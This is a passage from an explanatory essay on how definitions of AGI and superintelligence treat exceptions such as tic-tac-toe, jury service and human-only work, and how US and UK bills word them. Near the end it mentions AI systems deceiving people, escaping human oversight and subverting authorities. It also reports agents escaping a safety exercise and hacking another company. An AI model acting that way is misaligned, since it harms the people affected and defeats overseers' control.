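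In that example, all the money the patient pays goes to a relational job, but the human part is one conversation. Machines would outperform people at reading the scan, choosing the drug and filling in the insurance form. The nearly 50 million Americans who work in the fields that Imas lists may likewise spend much of their day on tasks that nobody needs a person to do. So even if these fields came to dominate the economy, they might add fairly few exceptions to an "essentially all" definition, unless the definition weighted tasks by what people spend on them.

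Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. Workers' share of national income might still fall a good deal. The claim applies best to rich countries, and Imas worries about poorer ones that depend on making commodities for them. It also depends on people having money to spend. The household in the example still had its £100 after machines took over making goods, but a household that relied on factory wages might not. In an earlier essay, Imas described how demand could collapse if the owners of machines already had everything they wanted and displaced workers could afford nothing.

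### Singers, yurts and new things to buy

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that spending will move towards human services for long. He argues that machines make new goods as well as making existing ones cheaper, and that people spend their money on the new goods.

Trammell asked Patel's listeners to imagine an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. Knowing only the goods of the time, the economist might expect people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they wanted, and then spend nearly everything on singers, whom no machine could replace. People did become vastly richer, but they bought things no Mongolian had thought of, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible. Trammell expects the same pattern again, though he told Patel it could go either way.

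If a good has a constant income elasticity of *e*, the share of income people spend on it grows in proportion to income^(*e* − 1). If *e* for singers were 1.5 and incomes rose a hundredfold, the share would rise by 100^0.5, or tenfold. Trammell says that incomes have risen more than a hundredfold since the Dark Ages, and that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet the share has stayed close to zero, so the new goods must have mattered a great deal.

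In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that household budgets show how rich and poor people spend when both can buy the same things, but not how people will spend once there are new things to buy. A rich medieval lord's budget, for example, doesn't show how an American with the same real income spends money today. The same objection applies to the habits of billionaires, which Imas cites in support of the relational sector.

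Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector also includes everyone whose job involves some human contact that customers would pay to keep. The reply has some merit. Recording lets one singer entertain millions of people, so low spending on singers need not mean we care little about human voices. Nurses can't reach millions of patients in the same way. But the argument then depends on how much customers would pay for human contact, which nobody has measured.

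The same uncertainty affects the machines' share. Patel pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because each extra transistor became worth so little. If people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough, those goods could become almost unlimited and still take a shrinking share of spending, leaving a larger share for work done by people. But new uses can reverse this. Renting an H100, a chip used to run AI models, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist. The price rose because improved models have made computing time more valuable.

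Patel added that only people care whether a person made the coffee. If machines come to trade mostly with each other, buying steel, electricity and research, none of that spending will go to baristas. The relational sector could then shrink as a share of the whole economy even as it takes a growing share of household spending.

### Trust and performance

The economist Anton Korinek, one of Sacher's co-authors, expects many human roles to fade as people come to trust AI, although performers may keep theirs. His distinction helps divide the occupations that Americans would keep for people, because distrust of AI explains some of those preferences much better than others.

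A parent may insist on a human childminder for fear that a machine would not notice a child choking. Ten years of safe machine childcare in other families would weaken that fear. A defendant may want a human judge because software might have hidden biases, and good testing could reduce that worry too. People seem to grow more comfortable with AI in private matters. In the month-long study of ChatGPT described earlier, the share of participants willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose.

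Chess audiences have no such fear. They already trust the program to find better moves than the players do, and this has not made the players less interesting to watch. More trust in AI is therefore unlikely to end human chess or human football.

Clergy are a mixed case. Much of a priest's work consists of advice and company, which parishioners might come to accept from a machine they trusted. But Catholics believe that only a validly ordained priest can absolve sins, and the Church ordains only baptised men. To them, a machine could not give absolution, however tactfully it heard confessions. This barrier has little to do with ability, since a nun with forty years' experience of listening to people cannot give absolution either.

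Korinek's prediction could still be wrong about childcare and courts. Even if they trusted AI, parents might think a child ought to grow up with people, and a defendant might think only a fellow citizen has the right to send someone to prison. Friis and Riley's ratings can't show how common such views are compared with distrust, because both would produce a high score. Repeating the survey every few years, as AI builds up a record in these jobs, would help to tell the two apart.

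### The moving goalpost

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a related argument about AGI, which one definition describes as a single system that can do all economically valuable tasks. They point out that automating a task tends to reduce its value, because the task becomes so much cheaper relative to human labour. People then move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including new ones. The list of valuable tasks therefore changes as AI advances, and the standard for AGI keeps moving further away. They write that human labour need not be superfluous even if machines one day do everything that people do now.

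They have some historical support. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did long calculations by hand. Machines made that work almost worthless, but people still had other work to do. Imas cites an estimate that six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. A machine that could do every paid task of 1940 would fail a test based on today's paid tasks.

The argument applies only to definitions that depend on economic value. Under the Statement's wording, long division is still a cognitive task even though nobody earns a living by it, so an AI that outperforms people at it still gets credit for that. A definition based on value can also stay fixed if it names a date, for instance by covering every task that people were paid to do in 2025.

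When past machines took over people's work, people could move to new tasks because the machines couldn't learn them. A loom could not learn to keep accounts. An AI that learned new tasks as quickly as people do could do each new job too. A clerk who lost work to such a system might retrain to certify where goods came from, one of the new jobs that Imas expects. But the AI could also trace the goods, probably faster, so the clerk would keep the job only if customers wanted a person to sign the certificate.

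## How the cases fare under different wordings of the definition

The clerk who certifies where goods came from keeps that job only if customers want a person's signature. A person can draw with a machine at tic-tac-toe whatever anyone prefers, because the rules allow no better result. These cases can cause separate problems for a definition, and rewording it to solve one may not solve the other. The table compares ten of the cases.

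| Task | Is there headroom? | Would an AI win a blind comparison? | Does a rule or preference exclude it? | Could that change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing tic-tac-toe | None | No, it would draw | No | No, perfect play always ends in a draw |
| Copying one figure | None | No, it would tie | No | Only if speed or a whole ledger counts |
| Forecasting elections | Some, but nobody knows how much | Roughly level in 2026 | No | Yes, if people are still short of the limit |
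| Testifying about a collision | Plenty | Probably, with a camera at the scene | Courts don't swear in software | The rule could, but nobody can go back to the scene |
| Painting a picture | Plenty | Sometimes it already does | Buyers pay more for human work | Yes, if the AI's work is good enough |
| Painting an original Banksy | Plenty | Possibly | Only Banksy can do it | No |
| Comforting a bereaved parent | Plenty | Often against strangers, untested against someone with the same loss | The parent may want someone who has lost a child | The preference might, but the AI will not have lost one |
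| Serving on a jury | Plenty | Untested | The law, and beliefs about legitimacy | The law could, the beliefs more slowly |
| Looking after a toddler | Plenty | Nobody could run one | Distrust and moral objections | Distrust could fade |
| Winning the world chess title | Plenty | Yes, easily | The organisers admit only people | Yes, but the audience might leave |

No task in the table has both problems. Tasks such as tic-tac-toe leave no room to improve on the best human performance, but any machine may attempt them. Tasks that people want to keep for people, such as jury service, leave plenty of room for improvement. Rewording the definition to deal with the first group therefore does not deal with the second.

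### One AI, five scores

An example with invented numbers shows how much the scoring method matters. Suppose a regulator lists 1,000 cognitive tasks and tests an AI against the best person at each. The AI ties at 40 human-ceiling tasks, such as short sums, and at 60 near-ceiling tasks, where neither side makes enough mistakes to separate them. It fails 80 human-origin tasks because it isn't human, and clearly beats the best person at the other 820.

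| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only clear wins | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| Count ties as well | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
| Count only clear wins, and drop human-origin tasks | 820 / 920 | 89.1% |
| Count ties, and drop human-origin tasks | 920 / 920 | 100% |
| Count ties, and weight tasks by spending | 100% − 30% | 70% |

The last row assumes that 30% of spending goes to the human-origin tasks. If "essentially all" means at least 95%, this AI qualifies as a superintelligence only under the fourth method. If it means at least 90%, counting ties is also enough by itself. If it means at least 80%, the AI qualifies under every method except weighting by spending.

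Weighting by spending has the advantage of giving tic-tac-toe almost no weight, but it can lower an AI's score because the AI succeeded. In the earlier household example, services from people grew from 20% to 50% of the budget because machines had made goods so cheap. If the household wanted a person for all of those services, an AI that could do everything else would drop from 80% to 50% without getting worse at anything.

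### Wordings that require a win and wordings that accept a tie

The Statement's phrase "significantly outperform" corresponds to counting only clear wins. By that count, the invented AI scores 82% and falls short, although it loses only on tasks that people want a person to do.

*Keep the Future Human*, an online essay on the race to build such systems, accepts ties with top human experts. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that handles "essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level" and can also learn new skills and apply its abilities in new areas. A draw at tic-tac-toe meets this standard, and so does forecasting as well as the best people. The invented AI's score rises to 92%, which still misses a 95% bar because accepting ties doesn't help with the 80 human-origin tasks.

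The word "expert" in the definition might exclude a few of these cases. Nobody is an expert at having seen a collision or having lost a child, and courts deliberately fill juries with ordinary citizens, so one could argue that these tasks have no expert level for an AI to reach. The argument wouldn't work for portrait painting or marriage counselling, which have experts.

The chapter also offers a practical test, under which a full AGI could do any job done mostly by computer or over the phone at least as well as the person who has it now. The bereaved father mentors over the phone, and an AI might listen and explain as well as he does, but it would not be the person the mother hoped would call.

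The same chapter reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond people "across all domains", including experts working together. This is less strict than Good's definition because the advantage can be in speed as well as quality. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as the clerk would copy the 10,000-line ledger in about 17 minutes, and would count as better even if it made as many mistakes. Grouping tasks into domains also hides exceptions such as tic-tac-toe, which is a tiny part of board games, a domain in which machines are far ahead.

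American lawmakers have used looser wordings. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains", according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. To be covered, the AI must also be able to work on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself to get around human control.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar first proposed a broader definition. The proposal in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. METR reports that AGI usually means matching people on the vast majority of tasks, so this standard for superintelligence was lower than the usual one for AGI. The best AI systems arguably met it already, since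 they forecast about as well as the best people and have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

The sponsors were inconsistent about whether the definition covers an AI that only matches humans. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued a press release with the summary on September 3, 2026, titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would exclude an AI that only matches it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

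Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23, and its text is now public. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) both use "exceeds". If these paraphrases are accurate, a tie no longer counts, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". But a journalist could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed", and the difference would decide whether tasks on which a system can at best tie humans count toward the definition.

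The table shows how the invented AI would do under each wording. Here "essentially all" means 95%, "most" means more than half, and each task counts as its own domain.

| Wording | Does a tie count? | Coverage | Score | Is the standard met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Statement | No | Essentially all tasks | 82% | No |
| *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, full AGI | Yes | Essentially all tasks | 92% | No |
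| Legisletter, 2025 Senate bill | Yes | Most domains | 92% | Yes, on this part of the definition |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | Yes | A broad range | 92% | Yes |
| Stan, on the introduced bill | No | Most domains or tasks | 82% | Yes |

None of the congressional wordings would need an exception for tic-tac-toe or juries, because an AI can fail at both and still cover most tasks. They also refer to "human" performance without specifying the best human. If the AI were compared with a typical adult, it might clearly win the 60 near-ceiling tasks too, which would raise its score for clear wins to 88%.

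Critics of the Sanders and Casar proposal have complained that it covers too much, not that no system could meet its definition. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

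### Counting a tie as enough

Yudkowsky's definition accepts optimal play in place of a win, which raises the invented AI's score less than accepting every tie would. The AI plays optimally at the 40 human-ceiling tasks, so its score rises from 82% to 86%. At the 60 near-ceiling tasks it only equals people, and both may still make occasional mistakes. To reach 92%, it would have to be optimal at those tasks too, and nobody could confirm that for a task like forecasting elections.

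Accepting every tie avoids that difficulty because a regulator only has to compare the AI with people. But systems that nobody would call superintelligent would then qualify. An AI that tied with the best people at all 920 tasks would also score 92%. It would be extremely useful, but no better than the best human at anything.

The definition could instead accept a tie with people only where they leave no room for improvement. This works when mistakes are easy to recognise. If proofreaders miss misprints or doctors make diagnoses that later tests disprove, there is room to do better, and an AI that only equals them hasn't passed. But in forecasting, the regulator could not tell whether an AI that tied with people was as good as possible or only as good as they are.

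Accepting ties doesn't solve the problem of how to count tasks. Suppose someone adds 1,000 short sums that both people and the AI get right. The AI's score for clear wins falls from 82% to 41%, because it now wins 820 of 2,000 tasks. With ties counted, its score rises from 92% to 96%, and it passes. Padding the list this way would therefore help a company's lawyers if only clear wins count, and prosecutors if ties count too.

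### Leaving out tasks that require a human

The surveys of AI researchers took this approach when they told respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as the advantage a person has in being accepted as a juror. This approach would raise the hypothetical AI's figure from 92% to 100% if ties also count.

The case for it is that anyone can make any task unwinnable for a machine by adding "done by a human" to its description. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers, but no machine could ever meet the added requirement that a human do it. If the regulator listed each of the other 920 tasks a second time with those words added, there would be 1,920 tasks, and the AI's score with ties would fall from 92% to 48% even though its capabilities had not changed.

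Specifying who must do a task can also rule out people. No mathematician can do a multiplication "done by a machine", but nobody would consider that a lack of mathematical ability.

A critic can reply that some of these descriptions reflect what people really want. Hardly anyone minds whether a person or a calculator multiplied two numbers, but the bereaved mother minds a great deal who is on the phone. The difference is real, but whether it belongs in a definition depends on what the definition is for. The Future of Life Institute mentions fears ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to extinction. Human-origin tasks matter for economic obsolescence, since people whom others will always pay as nurses or priests are not obsolete. They don't matter for extinction, since being unable to serve on a jury wouldn't make an AI that could kill everyone any safer.

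The main difficulty with excluding tasks is deciding which ones qualify. A nurse calculates doses, notices when a patient is getting worse, and sits with people who are frightened. If the regulator excludes nursing as a whole, an AI that gets doses wrong can still pass, but if all of nursing is kept, an AI that does every part better than any nurse may fail because patients want a person.

In a court case, the company would want human-origin tasks kept on the list, because each one counts as a failure and helps keep its system legal, while prosecutors would want them removed. With ties counted and a 95% bar, prosecutors would need to get 32 of the 80 tasks removed, which would bring the system's score to 920 out of 968, just over 95%. Both sides would therefore spend their time on the doubtful cases, where a decision is hardest to defend.

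Friis and Riley's survey could supply a ready-made list of the roughly 12% of occupations that Americans find it repugnant to automate. But its ratings of single occupations are rough, and the list would change as the public got used to AI. An AI could then come to count as a superintelligence because people had stopped objecting to machine childminders.

Lawmakers could leave the choice to experts instead. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board to give independent scientific and technical advice. AI experts could say how accurately a system calculates doses, but they have no special authority on whether a patient is right to want a human nurse.

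A less drastic rule, like the one in the researchers' surveys, would keep the dose calculations on the list and drop only the patient's wish for a person. Someone would still have to separate the wish from the tasks, but mistakes would matter less, because an AI that is bad at the rest of nursing would still fail to meet the definition.

### Hiding who did the work

Blind judging can test human-origin tasks without removing them. Suppose judges can assess the results of 50 of the 80 tasks, such as a poem or a letter of advice, without knowing who made them, and the AI clearly wins all 50. Its score rises to 97% if ties count, enough to pass a 95% bar, but reaches only 87% if only clear wins count.

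The remaining 30 tasks are harder to compare blind. In some cases it isn't possible, because a toddler will notice that the childminder is a machine, and jurors have to sit in a room together. In others a blind comparison is possible but would measure the wrong thing. Judges might prefer a fluent, invented account of the collision to an honest one with gaps, or the impostor's comforting words to those of a father who really lost his daughter. The court and the mother need the speaker's story to be true, and a blind judge can't check that from the words.

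A blind comparison is also hard to keep blind if one side is much better. A chess expert shown the moves from two games may recognise the program by its strength. This does no harm in chess, because the result of the game settles who played better. A poem has no such result, and a judge who suspects that it is too polished to be human work may mark it down. Researchers can ask judges who they think wrote each poem and check whether they gave lower marks to the poems they attributed to an AI. But this would not show that suspicion lowered the marks, since judges may also attribute a poem to an AI because they dislike it.

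Hiding the author may not always help the AI, as the low ratings for Todasco and Cesare's unlabelled stories suggest.

### Naming dangerous capabilities

British campaigners have avoided counting tasks. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament on September 8, 2026. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police).

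An AI could meet this definition even if it could only draw at tic-tac-toe and forecast elections no better than people. The public's preference for human police officers doesn't affect whether an AI qualifies, because an AI can get round the police without becoming a police officer. Humans may work together under this definition, since the AI's opponents are whole organisations.

The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar second test, for systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI only has to meet one of the two tests, so even if tasks without headroom somehow kept it from meeting the first, the second could still cover it. An earlier amendment that Sobel supported was narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international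 stability", so an AI would have to be capable of all three.

These wordings define a kind of danger more than a level of intelligence. A program that could disable every police and military network but couldn't hold a conversation might qualify under the British bill. Such a definition may suit a law meant to prevent disasters, but it would be a poor way to tell when AI had become better than people at most things.

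Proving that a system could defeat the authorities is also difficult, since nobody should find out by letting it try. ControlAI deals with this by naming four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

An AI has one of these skills only if it can act without meaningful human direction. A developer can commit an offence before any superintelligence exists by working to produce a "material" improvement in one of the skills.

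The definition of manipulation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of persuading people to act against their own interests. It covers getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to seriously harm them or others. Talking people into wrong quiz answers would not meet it. A stronger test would raise the same ethical objection whether a researcher or a government ran it.

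The opposite problem arises with the first skill, which AI systems already have. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios. The British draft allows for this by punishing work towards a material improvement in the skill rather than possession of it. But the draft leaves what counts as material to the judgment of a person with expertise in evaluating AI, so naming capabilities does not remove the need for a decision-maker.

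Sanders and Casar's "precursor characteristics" include a system's ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Under Roll Call's reading, the bill would ban far more than superintelligence, because nearly every advanced chatbot can deceive someone.

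The American bill has a separate pause on advanced AI, which applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. This threshold is much easier to check than a comparison with people. But it measures only the computing used in training, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

### Whether readers and courts would ignore the exceptions

Most readers will understand that "essentially all" allows exceptions such as tic-tac-toe. Courts also read laws with some common sense, and American judges often reject interpretations that lead to absurd results.

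But common sense doesn't remove every exception. A reader who ignores the 40 human-ceiling tasks in the invented example has 960 left, and the AI clearly wins 85.4% of them. If the reader also ignores the 80 human-origin tasks, the share rises to 93.2%, still below 95%. The tasks the AI still doesn't clearly win are all near-ceiling ones, such as forecasting elections or proofreading contracts. People pay for this work, so a reader has no obvious reason to ignore it.

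Judges may also tolerate less vagueness than ordinary readers, because people could go to prison. The American bill allows sentences of up to 20 years in some cases, and the British draft allows up to life. American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about what a criminal law means in favour of the accused. A judge might therefore refuse to guess whether "essentially all" means 90% or 95%, particularly if that determined whether someone had committed a crime.

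A ban on development could have some effect even if no system ever met the definition. The British draft makes it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence, so a company could break the law without succeeding. If a law combined that offence with the Statement's wording, prosecutors would have to show what the company was trying to build. Its lawyers could truthfully reply that the company had never aimed to beat people at tic-tac-toe, though that defence would probably not persuade a jury.

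No court is likely to face these questions soon. Cappelletti reports that the American bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026) writes in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government opposed it. It is also a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.
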